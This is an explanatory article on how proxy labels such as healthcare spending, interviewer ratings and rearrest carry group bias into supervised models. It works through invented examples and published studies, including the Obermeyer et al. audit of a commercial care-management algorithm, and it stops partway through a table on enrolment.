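# Biased outcome measures: how proxy labels such as healthcare cost and interviewer ratings carry group bias into supervised models

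## What a proxy label is and how it can be wrong

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that a statistical model learns to predict in place of the outcome its users care about. For example, a hospital that wants to know which patients need care might use what each patient cost, which is in its billing records. An employer that wants to know who will do a job well might use interviewers' ratings. A proxy usually correlates with the outcome, but the two can differ, and by more for one group of people than for another. A model trained on the proxy learns that group difference too.

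In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program works out a rule from past cases. Each case has features (X), the facts available at the time of prediction, and a label, the recorded result. During training, the program adjusts the rule to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels. The resulting model turns a new person's features into a score, often a probability, and the user picks a threshold above which to act. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) built such models for type 2 diabetes from US survey data on 18,000 adults. The simplest model uses age and body mass index to estimate a person's risk of diabetes. Its threshold is 1.5%, because earlier medical research suggests that patients above that risk typically benefit from screening.

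No step in this procedure checks whether the label accurately measures the intended concept. Supervised learning assumes that it does, as Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*.

### Why the true outcome is rarely in the data

Sometimes nobody can observe the outcome at all. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) contrast height, which people can measure with a ruler, with socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending. Social scientists call such abstractions constructs, which people can only infer from observable things such as income or pupils' test scores.

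In other cases the outcome depends on a fact that no file contains. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of welfare fraud, which requires that the claimant meant to deceive. The British Department for Work and Pensions used inaccuracy in the claim as its outcome, which groups honest mistakes with fraud.

Developers also use proxies because they are convenient. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) notes that insurance claims data are detailed because money depends on them, and that developers later reuse them for medical predictions nobody had in mind when the data were collected. In other cases, the outcome never happens. For example, a lender cannot know whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

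### The definition of label bias

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the true outcome, the thing the decision-maker cares about, and Y for the proxy label that the model predicts in its place. Their pairs include medical need and cost of care, recidivism and re-arrest, job performance and supervisors' reviews. Label bias is error in Y that differs systematically between groups whose true outcome is the same:

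E[Y − Y* | Y*, group A] ≠ E[Y − Y* | Y*, group B]

E stands for an average, and the bar means "among people with". There is label bias if the two sides differ for any value of Y*. When Y and Y* have different units, as cost and illness do, subtracting one from the other makes no sense. But Y* is the same on both sides and cancels, so we only need to check whether equally ill people in the two groups have the same average cost.

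One example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin of a finger. Let Y* be 1 if a patient's blood oxygen really is too low and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the device shows it as too low and 0 if not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the device detects 90% of true cases in group A and 60% in group B, and never gives a false alarm. Among patients with Y* = 1, the average error (Y − Y*) is −0.1 in group A and −0.4 in group B, and this difference between the groups is label bias.

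Now suppose the device catches 90% of true cases in both groups, but 10% of group A and 15% of group B have low oxygen. Over all patients, the average error is −0.010 in group A and −0.015 in group B. The gap arises only because group B has more cases to miss. Patients in the same condition get equally good readings, so there is no label bias. This is why we compare people with the same Y*.

Definitions of label bias vary. Li and colleagues compare how often Y equals Y* in each group. Under their formula, the harmless case just described would count as biased (99% agreement against 98.5%), but a label that errs upward for 5% of one group and downward for 5% of the other would not. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, come closer to the formula above. Where the true outcome is a cause of the proxy, they count the proxy as unbiased if it is independent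 of group given the true outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, this condition is equivalent to the formula above. Some authors, including Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), use the term more loosely, for any prediction that relies on a proxy. Their paper, *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, adds that disparities between groups can follow when the gap between proxy and true outcome correlates with the model's features.

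Every version needs a true outcome, Y*, which the data do not supply. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish label bias from data alone, only relative to a stated true outcome. For example, a dataset from the 1994 US census, much used in fairness research, labels people by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men do, compared with about a tenth of the women. The label may be a perfectly good record of income, but lower wages for women and unpaid housework distort it as a measure of what people contribute to the economy or the pay their skills deserve.

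Whether a record is a proxy depends on the choice of Y*, so specialists can classify the same record differently and both be right. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) treats failure to repay a loan as exactly the event that a lender wants to predict, while Guerdan and colleagues list loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness. For judgements such as whether a comment is hateful, Chew and colleagues allow that the true label may differ between annotators, so even the existence of a single Y* is an assumption.

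### Three kinds of gap

Records depart from true outcomes in three main ways.

- The record measures a different thing. Spending on a patient stands in for how ill the patient is, as in the commercial algorithm that *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined.
- The record measures the right thing, with an error that depends on the group. Pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, according to a study that Li and colleagues cite.
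- The record exists only where an institution acted. An offence enters the data if the police make an arrest, and a disease if a doctor diagnoses it.

A missing record can make a label wrong or leave it blank. When a database has no diagnosis for a sick patient, developers commonly label the patient "healthy", which is wrong. If a company never hired an applicant, it has no performance score for that person, so the label is blank. Guerdan and colleagues call only the blank cases "selective labels" and distinguish them from measurement error, although both can affect the same dataset.

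The boundaries between these gaps are not sharp. Promotions are not the same thing as skill, and they also reflect the prejudices of the managers who granted them. Still, it helps to ask which gap is causing the error, because the remedies differ. A better sensor would fix the oximeter's error, but more accurate spending records would still not measure illness. To tell the gaps apart, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment taken from earlier work on child welfare. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asking what worries remain, which will mostly be about the label.

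### Contamination and deficiency

Psychologists who study hiring worked on the same problem long before machine learning. They use the term "criterion" for the measure of job performance that a selection test should predict. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, takes its list of ways a criterion can mislead from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor. The list begins with deficiency and contamination. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) defines a criterion as deficient when it omits or underrepresents important parts of the job, and as contaminated when things that are not part of job performance influence it.

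A salesperson's yearly sales are a contaminated measure of performance because anyone sells more in a rich territory. They are also a deficient measure because they leave out time spent training new colleagues. These faults become label bias when they affect groups differently. In *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) stress that errors that inflate or deflate everyone's scores alike make a measure inaccurate without necessarily making it biased. Contamination becomes label bias if managers give women the poorer territories. Deficiency becomes label bias if women do more of the training, because a man and a woman of equal overall worth to the firm would then have different sales.

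The pair is useful mainly as a checklist. Asking what gets into the record, what it leaves out, and whether either affects groups unevenly will identify most candidates for label bias before any computation.

### Errors of other kinds

Random label error is unrelated to group and to the model's features. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate it with repeated ruler measurements of a person's height, each of which equals the true height plus a small error. With enough readings, the errors average out. The error in heights reported on dating websites, however, is related to gender. Men and women both overstate their height, but in a study Jacobs and Wallach cite, men did so more often and by more. Averaging over more profiles does not remove this error.

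A large dataset gives some protection against random error, because chance mistakes in many people's labels tend to cancel out. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* that if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent additive noise, adding features to the model generally improves its predictions of the true outcome as well as of the proxy. If the error is systematic, adding features may not improve predictions of the true outcome.

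Much error in human labels falls between these extremes. Chew and colleagues divide it into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing lapses such as fatigue. Only the lapses resemble random noise. A harsh annotator adds label bias if they are harsher towards one group or see mostly that group's cases, but not if they are equally harsh to everyone and see a random share of all cases.

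Features can also contain errors. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes two defendants, one Black and one white, who have made the same number of drug sales. The Black defendant probably has more drug arrests on file, so a model that uses past arrests as a feature will rate that defendant as higher risk. If the label is accurate, adding group membership to the features or fitting a separate model for each group is a straightforward fix. Training then gives an arrest less weight for the group in which it is less predictive. This fix relies on comparing predictions with an accurate label, so it does not work when the label itself is biased, which helps explain why the same paper calls label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

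Finally, a sample can be unrepresentative. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, probably because the training data contained too few recordings of Black speakers. The obvious fix is to collect more recordings, but when labels are biased, collecting more cases adds more of the same error. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), underrepresentation alone had no clear effect on fairness, while fairly weak label bias could make it preferable to leave a disadvantaged group out of the training data altogether.

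Li and colleagues saw something similar with the census data. They simulated a true outcome by raising the share of positive labels among women to match that of men, then used a fairness-seeking algorithm to choose whose labels to collect next. As data came in, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank when measured against the recorded labels but grew when measured against the simulated true outcome. Because the true outcome was simulated, the result shows that this reversal can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

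### What group averages can and cannot show

It is tempting to look for label bias by comparing the average label in each group. The comparison settles very little, because it mixes two quantities:

difference in average label = difference in average true outcome + difference in average error

The data contain only the left-hand side. Booth and colleagues give a simple example of a difference without bias. A tape measure that shows men are taller than women on average is working properly.

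The invented oximeter figures show that comparing group averages can't establish whether a label is biased. In both examples, 10% of group A and 15% of group B have low oxygen. If the device catches 90% of cases in each group, it flags 9% of group A and 13.5% of group B, so the averages differ even though the label is unbiased. If it catches 90% of cases in group A but only 60% in group B, it flags 9% of both groups. The averages then match, even though the label misses 40% of cases in group B, which has the greater need.

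### Calibration

A related check is whether the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. (Mhasawade and colleagues call this "sufficiency" and use "calibration" for the stricter condition that the average outcome also equals the score.) Calibration matters because a single threshold treats people alike only if a score means the same thing for all of them. The diabetes model that did not use race failed this check. At an estimated risk of 1%, about 0.5% of white patients and about 1.6% of Asian patients had diabetes.

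A score can pass the check and still be unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a hypothetical bank that scores applicants by postal district alone, ignoring the other information it has about them. If Black and white residents of each district default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many who would have qualified on their full records.

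Calibration, like label bias, is relative to an outcome. A model can be calibrated for Y and badly miscalibrated for Y*. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a diabetes model on doctors' diagnoses alone, with race among the features, and compared its scores with a label that also drew on blood tests. The scores understated the risk in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A developer who had only the diagnoses to check against could have found the same model well calibrated.

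## How a model learns the error in its label

The diabetes model trained on doctors' diagnoses understated people's risk even though nothing went wrong in its training. If the features predict part of a label's error, a model trained on that label also learns that part of the error.

### What training converges on

Many models learn by minimising squared error, the average of (label − prediction)². A model must give the same prediction to everyone with the same features, and the prediction that minimises squared error for that group is the average of their labels. If three patients with the same features cost $1,000, $2,000 and $6,000, the best prediction for them is $3,000. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction therefore approaches E[Y | X], the average label among people with features X. Models that predict yes-or-no outcomes usually minimise a different quantity,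 but their best prediction is also the average label, which is the share of positive labels.

Any label equals the true outcome plus an error, Y = Y* + (Y − Y*). Taking averages on both sides gives

E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[Y − Y* | X]

The first term on the right is the prediction the user wants. The second is the average label error among people with those features. The training data contain only the sum, so the program cannot separate the two terms.

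Errors that the features do not predict average out of the second term. The model learns the remaining errors the same way it learns real differences in the outcome.

### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 members each and are equally healthy. In each group, 400 people have one chronic illness, 300 have two, 200 have three and 100 have four. Each illness leads to $2,000 of spending a year in group A but only $1,500 in group B, perhaps because members of B live further from a clinic. A hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted spending reaches $6,000. (All these numbers are invented.)

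Counting each illness as $2,000 of need in both groups puts illness and spending in the same unit. The label error is then zero in group A and −$500 per illness in group B.

A model whose features include the number of illnesses and the group will predict spending perfectly. A member of A with three illnesses gets a prediction of $6,000 and qualifies. A member of B with three illnesses gets a prediction of $4,500 and would need a fourth illness to qualify. The hospital helps 300 people in A and 100 in B, and the 200 people it misses in B are as ill as 200 of those it helps in A.

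Every score in group B is too low, but the error changes the decision only for people with three illnesses. Those with one or two do not qualify in either group, and those with four qualify in both. The harm a biased score does therefore depends on how many people it moves across the threshold.

### Removing group from the features

Researchers call deleting group membership from the data "fairness through unawareness". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes this as generally insufficient because other features, such as where a person lives, can stand in for group membership.

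In the example, deleting the group feature removes the difference between the groups if the number of illnesses is the only feature left. The model then predicts the average of the two spending rates, $1,750 per illness. It predicts $5,250 for three illnesses and $7,000 for four, so at the $6,000 threshold everyone needs four to get help, and 200 people in A lose theirs. The hospital can lower the threshold to $5,250 so that anyone with three illnesses gets help.

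Now suppose the data also record which of two clinics each patient uses. 90% of group A use the east clinic and 90% of group B use the west clinic, whatever their health. Average spending per illness is $1,950 at the east clinic (90% of $2,000 plus 10% of $1,500) and $1,550 at the west clinic. Knowing the clinic improves the prediction of spending, so the model uses it. The table compares the three models at the lower threshold of $5,250.

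| Features | Prediction for three illnesses | Helped in A | Helped in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illnesses and group | $6,000 in A, $4,500 in B | 300 | 100 |
| Illnesses only | $5,250 | 300 | 300 |
| Illnesses and clinic | $5,850 east, $4,650 west | 280 | 120 |

Deleting group barely helps if clinic remains among the features. Most members of B still need four illnesses, and so do the few members of A who use the west clinic. The average gap in predictions between equally ill people in the two groups is now $320 per illness, compared with $500 in the labels. So a model can be less biased than its labels, but only to the extent that its features don't reveal group.

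Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the label error depends on group and not on any other feature. The bias a model inherits from its labels then equals the group difference in average label error, multiplied by how much the features shift the estimated probability of belonging to one group. In the clinic example that shift averages 0.64, so the inherited bias averages 0.64 × $500 = $320.

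The researchers tested the formula on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the true outcome. They made biased labels by adding an average of b points to each man's score and subtracting an average of b points from each woman's, with b between 0 and 2.5. The models used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces from a text. Gender was not among the features.

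The embeddings still contained information about gender. A second model, trained to predict gender from them, rated a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 99.6% of the time (this statistic is called the AUC, and guessing would give 50%). When the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other gendered words with neutral ones, the figure was still 81.2%. As b rose, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell, and at 2.5 it was effectively zero. The measured bias matched the formula almost perfectly. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the researchers had built the label error to fit the formula's assumption, and real reviewers' prejudices may be less uniform.

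Even features that don't directly reveal gender can carry label bias through the weights they get in training. Islev and colleagues give the example of public service. If women do more of it and the labels understate women's merit, the model will give public service too little weight. Deleting the public service feature would then remove a real qualification.

A gap in predictions does not prove that the labels are biased. Even with no bias in the labels (b = 0), the embedding models favoured women by 0.67 points when Islev and colleagues switched an application's gender cues. The researchers suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualifications that correlate with gender, so the models used gender cues in their place. Models with a richer set of features had almost no such bias. The researchers argue that missing information about qualifications could also explain why Amazon's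 hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which most commentators blame on biased hiring records.

### Stronger correlates, steeper effects

If a model inherits label bias through features that reveal group, the same label error should do more damage where those features are stronger. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments on this using seven datasets. (Its "proxies" are features that correlate with group, not proxy labels.) The researchers changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and left the test data unchanged. They repeated each experiment ten times.

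The main measure was the gap in true positive rates. A group's true positive rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome whom the model labels positive. The table gives the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points, for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the medical images. The second column gives the AUC of a model that predicts group from the other features.

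| Dataset, positive outcome and disadvantaged group | AUC for group | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, disease: women | 99.8% | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Adult, income over $50,000: unmarried people | 98.9% | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime, low violent crime: non-white communities | 98.5% | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Adult, income over $50,000: women | 93.5% | 8 | 21 | 55 |
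| Fitzpatrick17k, skin tumour: dark skin | 89.5% | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| German, good credit: aged 25 or under | 79.4% | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Compas, no reoffence: Black defendants | 69.4% | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables, employed: non-white people | 68.2% | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Once all the labels are changed, the gaps are largest in the four rows with the strongest correlates. In Compas and Folktables, where the features predict race only weakly, the gap did not change significantly even when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was wrong.

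Wrong labels can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. In the Folktables, Compas and German datasets, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell as well. The features could not separate the groups well, so the wrong labels lowered predictions for both. Similarly, everyone in the worked example needed four illnesses when the model had neither group nor clinic.

Datasets differ in many ways besides their correlates, so comparing rows is only suggestive. For a better test, the researchers kept the dataset fixed and removed the features most correlated with group, one at a time. As they removed these features, the gap grew more slowly with each increase in label bias. The change was larger for gender in Adult, which has strong correlates to remove, than in Folktables.

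This is a reason to delete correlates, and Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out a feature can improve predictions of the true outcome under certain conditions. But correlates often carry useful information too. The experiments also measure only the damage from the labels that the researchers changed, because their "unbiased" test data are random samples of the original datasets and keep any label bias those already had.

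### Why testing against the label finds nothing

Developers usually test a model on cases held back from training. Those cases have labels from the same source, so the test, like training, compares predictions with Y. In the worked example, the model that uses group predicts every patient's spending exactly. It is also perfectly calibrated for spending, since everyone with a score of $6,000 costs $6,000. Yet patients with that score have three illnesses in group A and four in group B.

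A model learns the error in its label whenever training succeeds. If the prediction equals E[Y | X], where Y is the proxy label and the features X include group, people with the same score have the same average Y in both groups, however biased Y is. Good calibration for the proxy label therefore shows only that the model fits its data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which a model stayed calibrated for the biased label as label bias increased, while its calibration for the true outcome got worse. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes this mechanism as harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias.

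Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how much label bias would overturn a calibration result. They used data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The scores passed a standard test of calibration between Black and white defendants when rearrest was the outcome. The researchers then assumed that the records for Black defendants were complete but that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. The test failed with as few as 20 such white defendants, all with a score of 8. When the researchers limited how many could share a score, 30 were needed.

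A score can also fail a calibration test for rearrest but be calibrated for reoffending. A score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data failed the test for rearrest, but it could have passed a test for reoffending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. In both cases the researchers searched for the arrangement of hidden offences that would change the result most easily. The figures therefore show only that a test against rearrest can't rule out that COMPAS is miscalibrated for reoffending.

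Other fairness measures have the same weakness. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) construct a classifier whose true positive rates for two groups are equal when measured on the recorded labels but 1/2 and 2/3 when measured on the correct ones.

### Why random error does less harm

When label error is random, the average error E[Y − Y* | X] is the same for everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show in an appendix that the model's prediction is then the correct prediction plus a constant. The constant is zero if upward and downward errors balance. Otherwise, every prediction shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of people stays the same.

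Yes-or-no labels are slightly different because an error can only reverse the label. If random errors reverse 10% of all labels, a person with a true probability of 0% has a 10% chance of a positive label, and one with a true probability of 100% has a 90% chance. A probability of 50% stays the same. The errors move probabilities towards 50%, but a formula in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) implies that people stay in the same order as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed.

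Anyone above 50% also stays above it. This is why, as *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves, a method that converges on the best predictions of the noisy label also converges on the best predictions of the true one under the same condition. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) restates a related result for training on unlimited data with a class of error measures called symmetric losses.

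Random error is mostly harmless to rankings and to averages of quantities such as cost, but it does more harm to probabilities that users take at face value. If chance reversed 10% of the diabetes model's labels, its lowest prediction would be about 10%, far above the 1.5% threshold for screening, and the hospital would screen everybody. The same error would also shrink real differences between groups, so that true rates of 10% and 30% would become 18% and 34%. Chew and colleagues cite research finding that training on error-prone labels can produce systematic bias even when the errors are unsystematic.

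### What more data does

A larger sample makes a model's estimate more precise, even when biased labels make it wrong. Suppose spending in the worked example varies from patient to patient, with the same averages as before, and the standard deviation among members of B with three illnesses is $4,500, equal to their average. An estimate from 25 such patients has a 95% margin of error of about $1,800, so it ranges from $2,700 to $6,300, which includes $6,000, the figure that reflects their need. With 2,500 patients, the range narrows to between $4,320 and $4,680. If the hospital treats spending as need, the larger sample gives it stronger evidence for a figure that is about $1,500 too low.

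Choosing the additional data carefully does not necessarily help. The census experiment by Li and colleagues, in which the accuracy gap shrank against the recorded labels and grew against a simulated true outcome, was part of a 2022 study of active learning. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which unlabelled cases are worth paying someone to label. The study compared five strategies:

- random choice
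- picking the cases about which the current model is least certain
- drawing extra cases from whichever group the model currently predicts less accurately
- drawing from that group but picking its least certain cases
- "fair active learning", which weighs uncertainty against the expected improvement in a fairness measure

For the census data, each strategy started with five men and five women and added labels one at a time, up to a limit of 200. The researchers repeated this over ten random splits of the data. Under fair active learning, the gap in true positive rates followed much the same pattern as the accuracy gap. It narrowed slightly and then levelled off when measured against the recorded labels, but against the simulated true outcome, women started behind and fell further behind.

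One reason is that the recorded labels made the wrong group look disadvantaged. Few of the women have a positive income label, so a model can match most women's labels by predicting a low income. The model was more accurate for women than for men on the recorded labels, but less accurate for women on the simulated true outcome. A strategy that uses the recorded labels to identify the worse-served group will therefore spend its budget on men.

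The researchers found the same pattern with real human labels. They used 1,471 tweets, each marked as offensive or not by about ten online workers. For each tweet, they kept the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between tweets in African American English and other tweets. They used an earlier set of majority votes, from workers instructed to consider context, as the true outcome. When the algorithm picked the least certain cases, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of tweet approached zero when measured against the biased labels but widened when measured against the majority votes.

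Comparing strategies by the recorded labels was also misleading. In the census data, picking the least certain cases appeared to be the fairest of the five strategies when measured against the recorded labels, but it was the least fair when measured against the simulated outcome. Results were similar for the tweets.

Li and colleagues do not claim that the simulated outcome realistically measures skill or economic contribution. The tweet labels were a deliberate worst case, and the majority votes may themselves be biased. Still, in both experiments, a developer who had only the recorded labels would have seen the gap closing and would have had no reason to stop.

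## Healthcare cost as a measure of medical need

The invented hospital that offers help to patients with high predicted spending closely resembles a real case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in October 2019 by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan, audited a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Outsiders who study commercial algorithms usually have only the results. These researchers also had the features, the label and the patients' later medical records, so they could measure the bias and trace it to its source.

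### The programme and the algorithm

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to pick the patients who would gain most. Such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

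Working out which patients would benefit most is hard because it means comparing each patient's future with and without the programme. Health systems simplify the task by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so the software only has to predict needs. But no medical dataset has a variable called "future health needs", as Obermeyer explained in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), a written statement to a US Senate committee. Developers therefore predict future spending instead.

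The paper does not name the product, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro. Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells it to hospitals. Its features are age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, all taken from a year of insurance claims. The manufacturer left race out of the features. The label is the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

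The researchers studied its use at a large academic hospital, which scored its patients during each year's enrolment period. It automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor received information about them and was asked to consider enrolling them.

The sample covers primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose care was covered by risk-based contracts, under which a hospital bears some of the financial risk of treating its patients. The main comparison is between 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and as no other race. Many appear in more than one year, so there are 100,009 yearly records, 11.9% of them from Black patients. All the patients had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and 28.8% through Medicare, the federal programme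 mainly for people aged 65 and over.

### Equal costs, unequal health

Black patients were sicker on average than white patients, with 1.90 active chronic conditions compared with 1.20. Their average spending was also higher, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, and they made up 17.7% of patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores but 11.9% of the sample. The spending and percentile figures alone would have suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, but because these patients were sicker, the averages can't show whether they got the help they needed.

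The researchers compared later spending on Black and white patients with the same score and found it nearly equal. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If anything, the scores slightly underestimated costs for Black patients. A developer who tested the algorithm against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found it well calibrated.

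Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that they had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers estimate that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. They extrapolated these figures from earlier studies of other patients, because the audit did not compare deaths.

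High scores gave patients access to the programme, which could have improved their health and distorted the comparison. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect within the year.

Healthcare cost was a biased label if we take the number of chronic conditions as the true outcome, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. A gap in health at the same score could also come from the features, as it did in the diabetes model without race.

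The overall averages hide this gap because Black patients are also sicker on average, which raises their spending. Their care costs $902 a year more on average. If the $1,801 gap is the same at every level of illness, their additional illness raises their average spending by about $2,700, and lower spending at each level of illness reduces it by about $1,800.

Patients with the same number of conditions can have different illnesses, since hypertension and cancer each count as one condition. When the researchers held the specific illnesses constant, the spending gap fell from $1,801 to $1,144. More than a third of the original gap therefore reflects which illnesses patients had, rather than differences in spending on the same illness. The remaining gap equals about 15% of the average white patient's spending.

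Leaving race out of the features did not prevent this bias. Autor (2025) notes in a set of lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, that Black and white patients with identical medical histories got identical scores. But those histories include the previous year's costs and procedures, which already reflect the gap.

### The simulation behind the 46.5% figure

To estimate how much the bias affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated a version of the list without it. They swapped white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Swapping raised the Black share at every threshold above the 50th percentile.

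A hospital should not expect a better label to produce the 46.5% figure that the paper's abstract gives as the result of remedying the disparity. The swaps used the conditions patients actually had, which cannot be known in advance. They also moved only Black patients in and only white patients out, whereas a hospital that took its sickest patients would also admit some white patients from below the threshold. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of the patients it ranked in the top 3% were Black.

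The simulation also concerns who is on the list, which is only a step towards enrolment. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the sample, so most patients above the 97th percentile did not enrol.

### Why equally ill patients cost different amounts

The audit measures the spending gap but does not test its causes. The researchers instead rely on earlier work, which suggests that both poverty and race itself contribute to the gap.

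Poor patients face barriers to care even when they have insurance. They may live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to take time away from work or children. They may also not know when a symptom calls for a doctor. To the extent that Black patients are poorer, these barriers lower their spending more.

Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or through patients' trust in them. A trial in Oakland, California, randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the preventive care offered. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the relationship between doctor and patient affects how much care people get, but preventive care is only one part of spending. Other studies link lower trust among Black patients to the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers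 left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Psychologists have also found that doctors perceive Black patients' intelligence and pain tolerance differently.

Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This is roughly what one would expect if people miss routine care and later need urgent treatment. Greater illness could also explain part of the pattern, since kidney failure was about twice as common among the Black patients (7% of yearly records compared with 3%).

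This evidence does not establish the right level of spending, since some of the gap could come from white patients receiving care they did not need. The cause of the gap does not affect the ranking, because a patient's rank depends on how their predicted spending compares with everyone else's.

### Three labels, three lists of patients

The researchers next trained three models that differed only in their labels. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted health, measured as the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None of the models used race. The researchers trained each model on a random two-thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third.

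The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. The middle columns give these patients' share of total costs, avoidable costs and active conditions among the test patients. A random 3% of patients would account for about 3% of each.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
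| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models find patients with high costs and many illnesses, and they differ by at most 4.4 percentage points on any of the three outcomes. Yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A developer who compared the models only on predictive performance could choose any of them without knowing how much the choice affected Black patients.

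The avoidable-cost model's label is still an amount of money, but switching to it from total cost closes more than half the gap to the model trained on chronic conditions (6.9 of 12.6 percentage points). This is probably because of the types of spending it counts. Barriers to ordinary care reduce spending on specialists but can increase later spending in the emergency department. Black patients in the sample averaged 0.35 emergency visits a year, compared with 0.19 for white patients.

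This is strong evidence that the label matters, because the researchers changed it while keeping the data, features and training method the same. It is weaker evidence about which label is best, because each model did best, as expected, on the outcome it was trained to predict, and the table doesn't show which outcome the hospital should care about.

### Whether doctors corrected the scores

According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth defended its product partly by saying that the score is one of many pieces of information hospitals use to select patients, and that the most important is the doctor's knowledge of the individual. The audit includes a test of this defence, because doctors at the hospital had a say in enrolment.

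The researchers compared the patients who actually enrolled with four simulated groups of the same size.

| How patients enter the programme | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
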